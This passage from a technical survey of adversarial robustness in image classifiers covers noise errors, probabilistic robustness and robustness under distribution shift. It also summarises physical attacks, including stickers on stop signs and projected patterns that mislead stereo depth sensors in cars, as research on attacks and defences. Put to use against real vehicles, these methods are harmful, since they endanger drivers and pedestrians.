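Natural shifts usually fall outside even the set of shifts that robust accuracy covers. Changes in class frequencies are excluded by definition, and most corruptions are too large. For example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves about three-quarters of an image's colour values by more than 8/255. Pairing the noisy images with different originals would not bring them within the set, because a noisy image is hardly any closer to other clean photographs than to its own original.

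New places and equipment can break the rule in two ways. A scanner with a slightly different brightness setting may shift every image by more than ε. And if just one in a thousand of the new inputs is of a kind the old source never produced, no complete pairing exists. A new sample of the same classes doesn't necessarily break the rule, since two samples can contain entirely different photographs and still come from the same population, in which case the distance between their sources is zero. But collectors rarely reproduce a population exactly, and the differences in subject and framing need not stay within a few colour levels.

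High robust accuracy guarantees good performance only under small shifts, such as slight sensor noise or rounding. Low robust accuracy proves that the classifier would make many errors on some nearby population of images, but they may be images that only an attack would produce.

Small changes can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy even when no adversary chose them. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on noisy ImageNet photographs and tested it on images with the most severe Gaussian noise in the corruption benchmark. Its accuracy was 57% when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% on the benchmark's published copies, which were JPEG-compressed. People find it hard to see the difference between the two versions.

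### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argue that errors on randomly noisy images are closely related to adversarial examples, since a classifier that sometimes misclassifies an image with random noise added will probably also misclassify some image very close to the original.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes, and lies at an L2 distance *d* from an image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. As in randomized smoothing, only the movement towards the boundary matters, and it is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds *d*:

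$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{or}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 away.

The length of the noise depends on the number of dimensions, even though that number doesn't appear in the formula. The squares of *n* noise values add up to about *n*σ², so a typical noise vector has length σ√*n*. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, that is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The network classifies the photograph correctly after 99% of random changes of that length, yet there is an error at a distance of 0.23, about 170 times closer. If the attacker spreads that smaller change evenly over the photograph, each colour value moves by about 0.15 of a level. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has length 5.54 and the error is about 24 times closer.

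The boundary moves away slowly as errors in noise become rarer. At σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.48 away when the error rate is one in a million, only about twice as far as when it is 1%. For the boundary to reach the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the classifier could err on no more than about 3 in 10 million noisy copies. An ordinary noise test, with a few thousand copies of an image, is too small to distinguish such a classifier from one whose boundary is at 0.4.

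The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues compared its predictions with measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Some of that extra distance may be because PGD missed closer errors.

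Individual images can differ from the prediction by much more. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that this boundary is 0.246 from the photograph, and a search aimed at a chosen class found an error reasonably close to that, at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur. If the indri boundary were also flat, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies as indris, so that boundary probably curves away from the photograph.

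The assumption fails in the other direction for the digit classifier that Madry and colleagues trained to resist small changes to each pixel. This network resists small attacks far better than an ordinary network, but with noise of σ = 0.3 its accuracy is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It appears to round pixel values towards black or white, and noise pushes some pixels past the rounding threshold.

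Without any assumption about the decision boundary, we can infer little about an image from a classifier's errors on noisy copies of it. For example, a classifier could be right on every image within a distance of 5 from a CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong on every image further away. At σ = 0.1, nearly all the noisy copies are further than 5 from the photograph, so the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong, but its nearest error is 5 away.

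For the noisy images themselves, however, the median distance to the nearest error has a strict upper limit. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how normal noise spreads, implies that if a classifier errs on a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary reaches the limit. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and found that it was already close to the limit. A developer would therefore have to reduce the error rate in noise to make the noisy images much safer from attack.

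Evaluators can also use this connection as a quick check on a defence. If a defence has moved a fairly flat boundary further from the inputs, the error rate in noise should fall. Ford and colleagues tested several defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that earlier work had shown to disrupt gradients without removing errors, and none improved accuracy in noise. The check can mislead in both directions. The digit classifier would fail it despite being robust to small changes, and training on noise alone can improve accuracy in noise without protecting much against attacks.

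### Between the average and the worst case

The distance to the nearest error can be a poor guide to how fragile an individual prediction is, even where it predicts average behaviour fairly well. Scher and Trügler argue that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure of robustness to accidents such as measurement errors. Suppose a weather classifier uses readings from two instruments, the first with a typical error of 0.1 units and the second with a typical error of 2 units. One forecast would change if the first reading were 0.5 units higher, and another would change if the second reading were 2 units higher. The first forecast is more fragile by distance, but if the errors are normally distributed, they would change it only about 3 times in 10 million, while they would change the second 16% of the time.

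Scher and Trügler model the likely errors for each input separately, then sample from them to estimate the chance that the prediction changes. They give the example of an insurance company that wants to show a rejected customer that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. Their method suits inputs with only a few dimensions, because it has to sample the possible errors thoroughly.

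Probabilistic robustness applies a similar idea to images. For an input *x* with label *y*, it is the chance that the classifier is still correct after a random change within the budget:

$$\text{PR}(x)=P_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],\qquad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

A test that applies random changes to existing inputs falls between an adversarial test and a distribution-shift test. The changes stay within a budget around an old input, as in an adversarial test, but they come from a fixed distribution, often uniform, that doesn't depend on the classifier's weaknesses, as in a shift test. An evaluator can estimate the chance that the classifier is correct after a random change, then average it over the test set or count the inputs for which it is at least 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.01, an input passes if at most 1% of random changes cause an error. As ρ falls to zero, the count approaches robust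 accuracy, apart from errors so rare that random sampling would never find them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training for robustness to most changes instead of all, to avoid some of the accuracy loss that adversarial training causes.

The average chance also gives a guarantee about accuracy under a shift. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) proves that if a classifier has clean accuracy α, a random process changes the true label of a share *a* of inputs, and the classifier's output changes with average probability *b*, then its accuracy on the altered inputs is at least α − *a* − *b*. For example, with 95% clean accuracy, 1% changed labels and 3% changed outputs, accuracy on the altered inputs is at least 91%. The guarantee holds even for large changes, such as thick fog, and *b* can be estimated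 without labels. But it covers only the random process that the evaluator sampled, whereas robust accuracy covers every process within the budget.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured both kinds of robustness for 229 networks. The table gives results for one design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The random changes are uniform, with a limit of 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12 on each colour value. Zhang and colleagues leave out images that the network already misclassified. The columns marked "all images" count those images as errors, by multiplying the published score by clean accuracy:

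| Training | Clean accuracy | Random changes to 0.03, initially correct images | Random changes to 0.03, all images | Random changes to 0.12, all images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network still gives the right answer after 97.64% of random changes to images it classifies correctly, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. But for every image, AutoAttack finds a change that causes an error.

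Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it. Their scores support this only for images that the network classified correctly before any change. Over all images, the adversarially trained network is about 9 points less accurate than the ordinary one under random changes of up to 0.03, because it makes more errors on unchanged images. It becomes the most accurate of the three at 0.12. Zhang and colleagues justify leaving out misclassified images by pointing out that a consistently wrong answer is not meaningful robustness, and cite a paper that assigns such images a robustness of zero. But scoring these images as zero, as the "all images" columns do, has a different effect from leaving them out.

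A probabilistic score also depends on the type of noise, so the score is incomplete without the noise type. When each colour value can change by at most 0.12, the ordinary network remains correct on 47.1% of random changes with uniform noise and 30.6% with Gaussian noise, again counting only images it initially classified correctly. For the adversarially trained network, the figures are 94.9% and 91.5%.

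The number of samples limits how small a chance of error the test can detect. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random changes per image. An image on which 2% of changes cause an error should fail the test at ρ = 0.01, but about 40% of the time, 100 samples will include at most one error and the image will pass. Even if the classifier labels all 100 samples correctly, the true chance of error could plausibly be as high as 3%.

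## Whether robustness to attack predicts accuracy under natural shift

A classifier that resists attacks might also be more accurate on images from new cameras, new places or bad weather. High robust accuracy guarantees this only for very small shifts, but the training that produces it could still help with larger ones. Researchers have looked for such a benefit by testing many networks on shifted photographs. They first have to separate it from the effect of being a better classifier overall.

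### Accuracy beyond the trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example with two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on clean images to 75% on shifted images, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model ranks higher by accuracy under the shift, although it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. Under that ranking, any method that raises clean accuracy can look as if it makes a model more robust to shifts.

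The size of the drop isn't a fair measure either, because ordinary models with different clean accuracies don't all lose the same number of points. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with a trend fitted to ordinary models. If β(*x*) is the accuracy under the shift that the trend predicts for a clean accuracy of *x*, a model's effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

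The trend is a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a log-odds scale, log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Suppose the trend predicts 68% accuracy under the shift for a model with 80% clean accuracy, and 81% for a model with 90%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −5.

A method can produce high effective robustness and still do harm if it lowers accuracy on both the original and the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a given model's accuracy under the shift. If the 80%/75% model was made from an ordinary one that scored 90% and 81%, its effective robustness is +7 but its relative robustness is −6. The ordinary model is the better choice for classifying the shifted images.

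### Tests on 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They describe 78 ordinary models, 86 with some method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data. (These groups add up to 194, not 204.)

Seven of the tests use natural shifts, meaning unaltered images. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built one of them, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set. People are about equally accurate on the two sets, so an ideal classifier should be too. ObjectNet, another of the natural shifts, varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects. The synthetic tests include PGD attacks with L-infinity budgets of up to 2/255 and ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark.

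Among ordinary models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00, and on ObjectNet nearly as well, at 0.95. Clean accuracy does not predict robust accuracy in this way. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that ordinary models have almost no robust accuracy, whatever their clean accuracy, while several special training methods produce a fair amount.

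Adversarial training and most other robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Training on far more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. At best, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the trend.

Adversarial training did help on video tests, the natural tests that most resemble an attack. A model has to classify a frame and its near-identical neighbours and is scored on its worst answer, which makes the test a small adversarial search. On two video collections, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. However, their relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50 models, so ordinary models were still more accurate.

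Taori and colleagues also checked whether effective robustness on synthetic tests predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. They conclude that synthetic tests are at most weak predictors of robustness to natural shifts. Hoak and colleagues likewise found almost no link between average accuracy on image tasks and robust accuracy at 1/255. The attacks behind the −0.05 correlation were weak, however, and it pools very different training methods, so adversarial training could still help with particular shifts.

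Adversarial training seems to help with ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points on it. This may be because a painting keeps an object's shape but loses much of the fine texture that ordinary networks use.

Adversarial training may make networks less robust to the shift from ImageNet to ObjectNet. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than the ordinary ones did, but about the same share on ImageNet-C. According to the paper, this is because adversarial training makes a network depend more on cues such as the background, which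 ObjectNet makes unreliable.

Comparing the shares of clean accuracy that models keep under a shift controls for clean accuracy less well than comparing each model with the trend. In the illustration above, ordinary models with 80% and 90% clean accuracy keep 85% and 90% of it, respectively, so a less accurate model keeps a smaller share even if it is exactly on the trend. This may explain part of the ObjectNet result.

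### Noise and blur against fog and contrast

Corruption tests give a more detailed picture, because adversarial training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained the same network design in several ways and tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy averaged over five levels of severity:

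| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
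| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under every kind of noise and three of the five kinds of blur. It slightly lowered accuracy under the other two kinds of blur, and also lowered accuracy under fog and contrast changes.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how the results are averaged. Mean accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but the benchmark's usual score got worse. That score divides a network's error under each corruption by the error of an ordinarily trained network, then averages the ratios. Adversarial training cut the error under glass blur from 43% to 20%, a ratio of 0.46, but raised the error under brightness changes from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.55. The ratios averaged 1.08, so adversarial training scored 8% worse than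 ordinary training.

Lower clean accuracy accounts for some of the losses. The adversarially trained network is almost as accurate on brightness-altered images as on uncorrupted ones, so it scores below the ordinary network there only because its clean accuracy is lower. Fog, however, lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 14.6 points and the ordinary network's by 6.3.

The evidence on contrast is mixed. In Yin and colleagues' results, changes in contrast lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by about 10 points and the ordinary one's by 14. But Ford and colleagues tested a different pair of CIFAR-10 networks and found that, at the highest severity, the ordinary network scored 85.7% and the adversarially trained one 55.3%.

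Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. An image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies making up the gradual changes across large areas and high frequencies making up the fine detail. Most of a photograph's strength is in the low frequencies. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it mainly disturbs the fine detail, where the photograph is weak. Many blurs remove that detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies. On this account, adversarial training and noise training both make a network ignore fine detail and depend on broad patterns, which helps when the fine detail is disturbed but not when the broad patterns are.

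To test this, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed L2 length, restricted to chosen frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but far more when it contained high frequencies.

They also trained a network with a filter in front that removes high frequencies, using no noise or attacks in training. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.5% under shot noise and from 56.8% to 87.7% under glass blur, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% under fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under contrast changes. This is better evidence than the comparison of training methods, because removing fine detail alone produced both the gains and the losses.

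However, the account fails in one of Yin and colleagues' own tests. They trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs carry more of their information in the low ones. Matching fog's frequencies also doesn't reproduce the way its waves line up into smooth patches.

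The account also does not mean that a filter would stop attacks. An ordinary network is sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker can find errors without using fine detail. PGD attacks on an adversarially trained network mostly change the lower frequencies.

The pattern could differ on other data. Yin and colleagues did not test adversarial training on ImageNet, though they found that noise training there again improved accuracy under noise and reduced it under fog and contrast changes. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, report that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

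The last column of the table matters most to a developer who cares mainly about corruptions. AutoAugment trains on a varied mix of image transformations selected to improve clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast transformations to keep the test fair, and it still beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation. It had the best average of the four methods, and it used no attacks during training.

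### Features for new tasks

Adversarial training may be more useful in transfer learning, where developers take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further on images from a new task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 12 such tasks.

When only a new final layer was trained and the rest of the network was kept fixed, the adversarially trained networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks, with a mean over the tasks of 73.6%, compared with 68.5% for ordinary networks. Much of the difference came from CIFAR-10 (95.5% against 81.3%) and CIFAR-100 (81.2% against 60.1%). The gain averaged 2.7 points over the other ten tasks. When the whole network was retrained, the mean gain over all 12 tasks was only 0.8 points.

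Image resolution may explain why the CIFAR tasks stand out. Salman and colleagues enlarged the small CIFAR images to ImageNet size. The enlarged images lack fine detail, so a network that ignores fine detail loses little. For most of the other tasks, the best networks had trained against changes about a tenth as large as the best ones for CIFAR.

These results concern what a network has learned rather than how it copes with a shift by itself, because developers who use transfer learning have labelled images from the new task. A classifier that meets a shift in use has to answer without such images.

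### Whether robust accuracy survives a shift

Robust accuracy is measured on one population of images, and it can fall when the population changes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) shows that robust accuracy can depend on the form of the data even when the task is equally easy without an attacker.

In the paper's theoretical example, each input is a list of numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose there are 3,072 numbers and an attacker can change each by up to 8/255. If the class depends only on whether the first number is above one half, a perfect classifier is vulnerable only when that number is within 8/255 of one half, about 6% of the time. If the class depends on whether the average of all the numbers is above one half, the attacker can push every number the same way. At least 92% of inputs are then vulnerable,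 although the classifier has 100% clean accuracy. A one-to-one rearrangement of the inputs turns one problem into the other.

Ding and colleagues then altered real images without obscuring their content, for example by smoothing handwritten digits or pushing the colours of CIFAR-10 photographs towards the extremes. Ordinary networks trained on each version had similar clean accuracy, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely between versions. Even gamma correction, a standard brightness adjustment, affected robust accuracy. The researchers trained new networks for each version, so the result concerns training methods. A method that gives high robust accuracy on one dataset may give much less on photographs taken in different light.

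Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested networks without retraining them. They attacked 706 robust networks on both the usual test images and shifted ones, including corruptions and newly collected photographs. On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity budget, 20 points for CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget, and 27 points for ImageNet. (The paper's introduction gives 18, 31 and 24, which seem to average in a separate test with unfamiliar attacks on the usual images.)

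Three CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 8/255, illustrate the range:

| Network | Clean accuracy, usual images | Accuracy without attack, shifted images | Robust accuracy, usual images | Robust accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (2019) | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| PreActResNet-18 (2020) | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

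The 2023 network is less accurate on shifted images even without an attack, and its correct answers on them are also easier to overturn. On the usual images, 76% of its correct answers survive the attack, compared with only 58% on shifted images.

Li and colleagues report that the most robust networks lose the most under a shift, and describe this as diminishing returns. This is true in percentage points, since the first network in the table loses 26 points of robust accuracy and the last loses 18. But the first keeps 63% of its robust accuracy, while the last keeps only 58%. The first network's lead shrinks from 27 points to 19, so most of the progress on the usual test images remains under the shift.

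Robust accuracy under many of these shifts rises linearly with robust accuracy on the usual images. Clean accuracy follows a similar pattern under natural shifts. Li and colleagues extend this linear trend to estimate that existing methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet images. More data, larger networks and better architectures did little or nothing to raise robust accuracy under shift above what the trend predicts, although a few adversarial training methods showed promise.

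Results also differ widely between shifts, which the average does not show. For CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity budget, robust accuracy fell by 30 points in fog and 32 under contrast changes, but by 9 under Gaussian noise. This pattern fits the frequency account, but one training method was an exception. It lost 46 points under the same Gaussian noise, and its robust accuracy on the usual images did not predict this drop.

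Training on varied sources may help robustness carry over to new kinds of images. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust networks on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind they had not seen. Both robustness measured by attacks and certified robustness carried over. The visual similarity between the new images and the training images poorly predicted how well robustness carried over.

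### Large pretrained models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tests 36 newer and larger models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They include vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text.

The paper's term "attacks" covers the ordinary corruptions of ImageNet-C, the renditions of ImageNet-R, random changes, geometric patterns and inserted objects. Every model gets the same altered images, and no program searches for images that a particular model gets wrong. Most of the evidence is therefore about distribution shift, and it doesn't show how these models would fare against PGD or AutoAttack.

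The paper measures the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, averaged over the six types of test. Across the models, this failure rate falls by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images, from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion on the fitted line. The true effect of data may be smaller, because models trained on more images also tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59), and the line doesn't separate the two effects. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points.

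The quality of the data also seems to matter. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on a curated collection of unlabeled images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close but used about 155 times as many training images. Most CLIP models did worse than the trend for their amount of data, and the researchers suspect that the quality of image-text pairs collected from the web is the reason.

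Training on one kind of alteration gave only partial protection. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns, the networks became robust to patterns of a different structure, but not to patterns in new colours.

Label errors can hide effective robustness in comparisons between large models, as they did for image-and-text models on ImageNet-Hard before researchers corrected its labels. Comparisons can also depend on the severity of the shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage at one severity can disappear when the shift is only slightly stronger, and that large pretrained models are also sensitive to severity. Testing at a single level of fog or noise may therefore lead to choosing the wrong model for slightly worse conditions.

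## Attacks on deployed systems and the attackers they face

In a laboratory test, the attack program usually passes its image to the classifier as a file, with every pixel value exactly as calculated. An attacker who wants to fool a car's classifier has to change something in the street and let the car's camera photograph it. Distance, angle and lighting alter the image, the sensor adds noise, and software crops and resizes the picture before classification. A change of a few colour levels may be lost in the process. In slides from a 2024 conference, Mathis Hammel shows an image of a "speed limit 50" sign that he altered until a classifier classified it as a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. When he gave the classifier a smartphone photo of the altered image instead of the file, it labelled the sign "speed limit 50" again.

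### Attacks that survive a camera

An attacker can allow for the camera by searching for a change that works on average over many conditions:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here *t* is one combination of distance, angle, lighting and noise, *T* is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make to the object. At each step, the attack program simulates a batch of random conditions and follows the average gradient, much as Athalye and colleagues did against defences that add randomness.

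The resulting pattern is usually visible, because it must show up from far away and in poor light. Δ therefore often limits the area the attacker may cover, for example with a few stickers, but not how much the colours within it may change. The average covers only the conditions the attacker thought to simulate, so fog or a dirty lens may still defeat the attack.

A deployed system rarely relies on a single picture. A car, for example, photographs a sign many times as it approaches, and its software can combine the answers or compare them with a map or another sensor. A wrong answer on one picture then matters only if it changes the final decision.

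### Traffic signs

In the best-known physical attack, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. The attack succeeded in 100% of the images from their laboratory tests and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves and had full access to it. It only had to identify the sign in a picture, whereas a car's own sign-recognition system, which they did not test, also has to find the sign in the scene.

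*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's perception system in real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to the model.

An attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four unnamed car models from 2023 and 2024. They used hiding attacks, which are meant to stop the car from reporting a sign, and chose the three (from 2018, 2019 and 2022) whose designers had shown physical success against unfamiliar recognition models. None of the designers had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks.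 They calculated each one using two public sign detectors, printed the patterns, and drove each car past the signs three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations. The attack failed every time in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, but no attack hid the speed-limit sign from it. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the attacks' designers had reported against unfamiliar models.

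Part of this gap arises because the designers averaged success over individual frames, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. They also tested each combination in only three drives, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. But the reported rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while the two that worked had reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%.

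Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### What sign memory does to an attack

Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the attacks failed because the cars keep signs in memory. To test this, they showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Such a car has to detect a sign only once, so a hiding attack must succeed whenever the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the car report a sign that does not exist, has to succeed only once.

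If there are *m* such moments, and the attack succeeds at each one independently with probability *q*, then

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden})=q^m\qquad\qquad P(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-q)^m.$$

With *q* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack 96.9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula, with a separate success rate for each distance, to estimate how stop-sign attacks would fare against a system with memory. The last two columns are for attacks with full access to a research detector, tested outdoors with printed patterns:

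| Hiding attack | Reported success on unfamiliar models | Combinations that fooled a car | Average success per frame | Estimated success against memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| From 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| From 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The estimates are probably too low because they treat the moments as independent. A sticker that hides the sign in one frame will usually hide it a fraction of a second later too. At the extreme, if an attack with a 50% success rate worked either for the whole approach or not at all, it would hide the sign on 50% of drives instead of 3.1%.

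The results from the cars don't clearly support the explanation either. The one car without sign memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that any attack fooled has sign memory.

A car's memory of the signs it has detected could make false signs a bigger danger than hidden ones. The estimated success rate of false-sign attacks using the 2019 method was 87.6% with full access to the detector and 64.2% on unfamiliar detectors. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, so the greater danger remains a prediction. They also left out attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another. How memory affects those attacks would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it doesn't, the attack has to work when the car first detects the sign, from far away.

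A second source of information could catch some of these errors, but many cars may not use one. Wang and colleagues found that 13 leading US brands offer sign recognition, and 12 of them mention only a camera in their manuals and on their websites.

### Misjudging distance

Extra sensors don't help if the same pattern misleads all of them. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. This task differs from classification because the output is a distance.

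An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the shift is larger when the object is closer. If *B* is the gap between the cameras, *F* their focal length in pixels and *s* the shift in pixels, the distance is *FB*/*s*. With *F* = 1,000 and *B* = 0.12 metres, a shift of 6 pixels gives a distance of 20 metres. To find the shift, the software has to match each point in one picture with the same point in the other. On a regular pattern of stripes, many points look alike. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels and the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it may find a shift of 10 pixels instead of 6 and report a distance of 12 metres.

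Sara Rampazzi's team at the university, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it really was, close enough to trigger automatic braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site.

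Ordinary fences can have the same effect, so the failure can happen without an attacker. Rampazzi's team therefore changed how the software handles repeated patterns instead of training the models on more examples of them. The change should help with both attacks and ordinary fences.

### What attackers are free to do

These physical attacks are all demonstrations by researchers. They show that an attack is possible under the conditions tested, but whether an attacker would use it depends on what other options they have.

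*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by the limits on the attacker's input. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped make small changes famous with an image of a panda, altered slightly so that a classifier labeled it a gibbon.

| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with no difference that a person could detect | No compelling example found |
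| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
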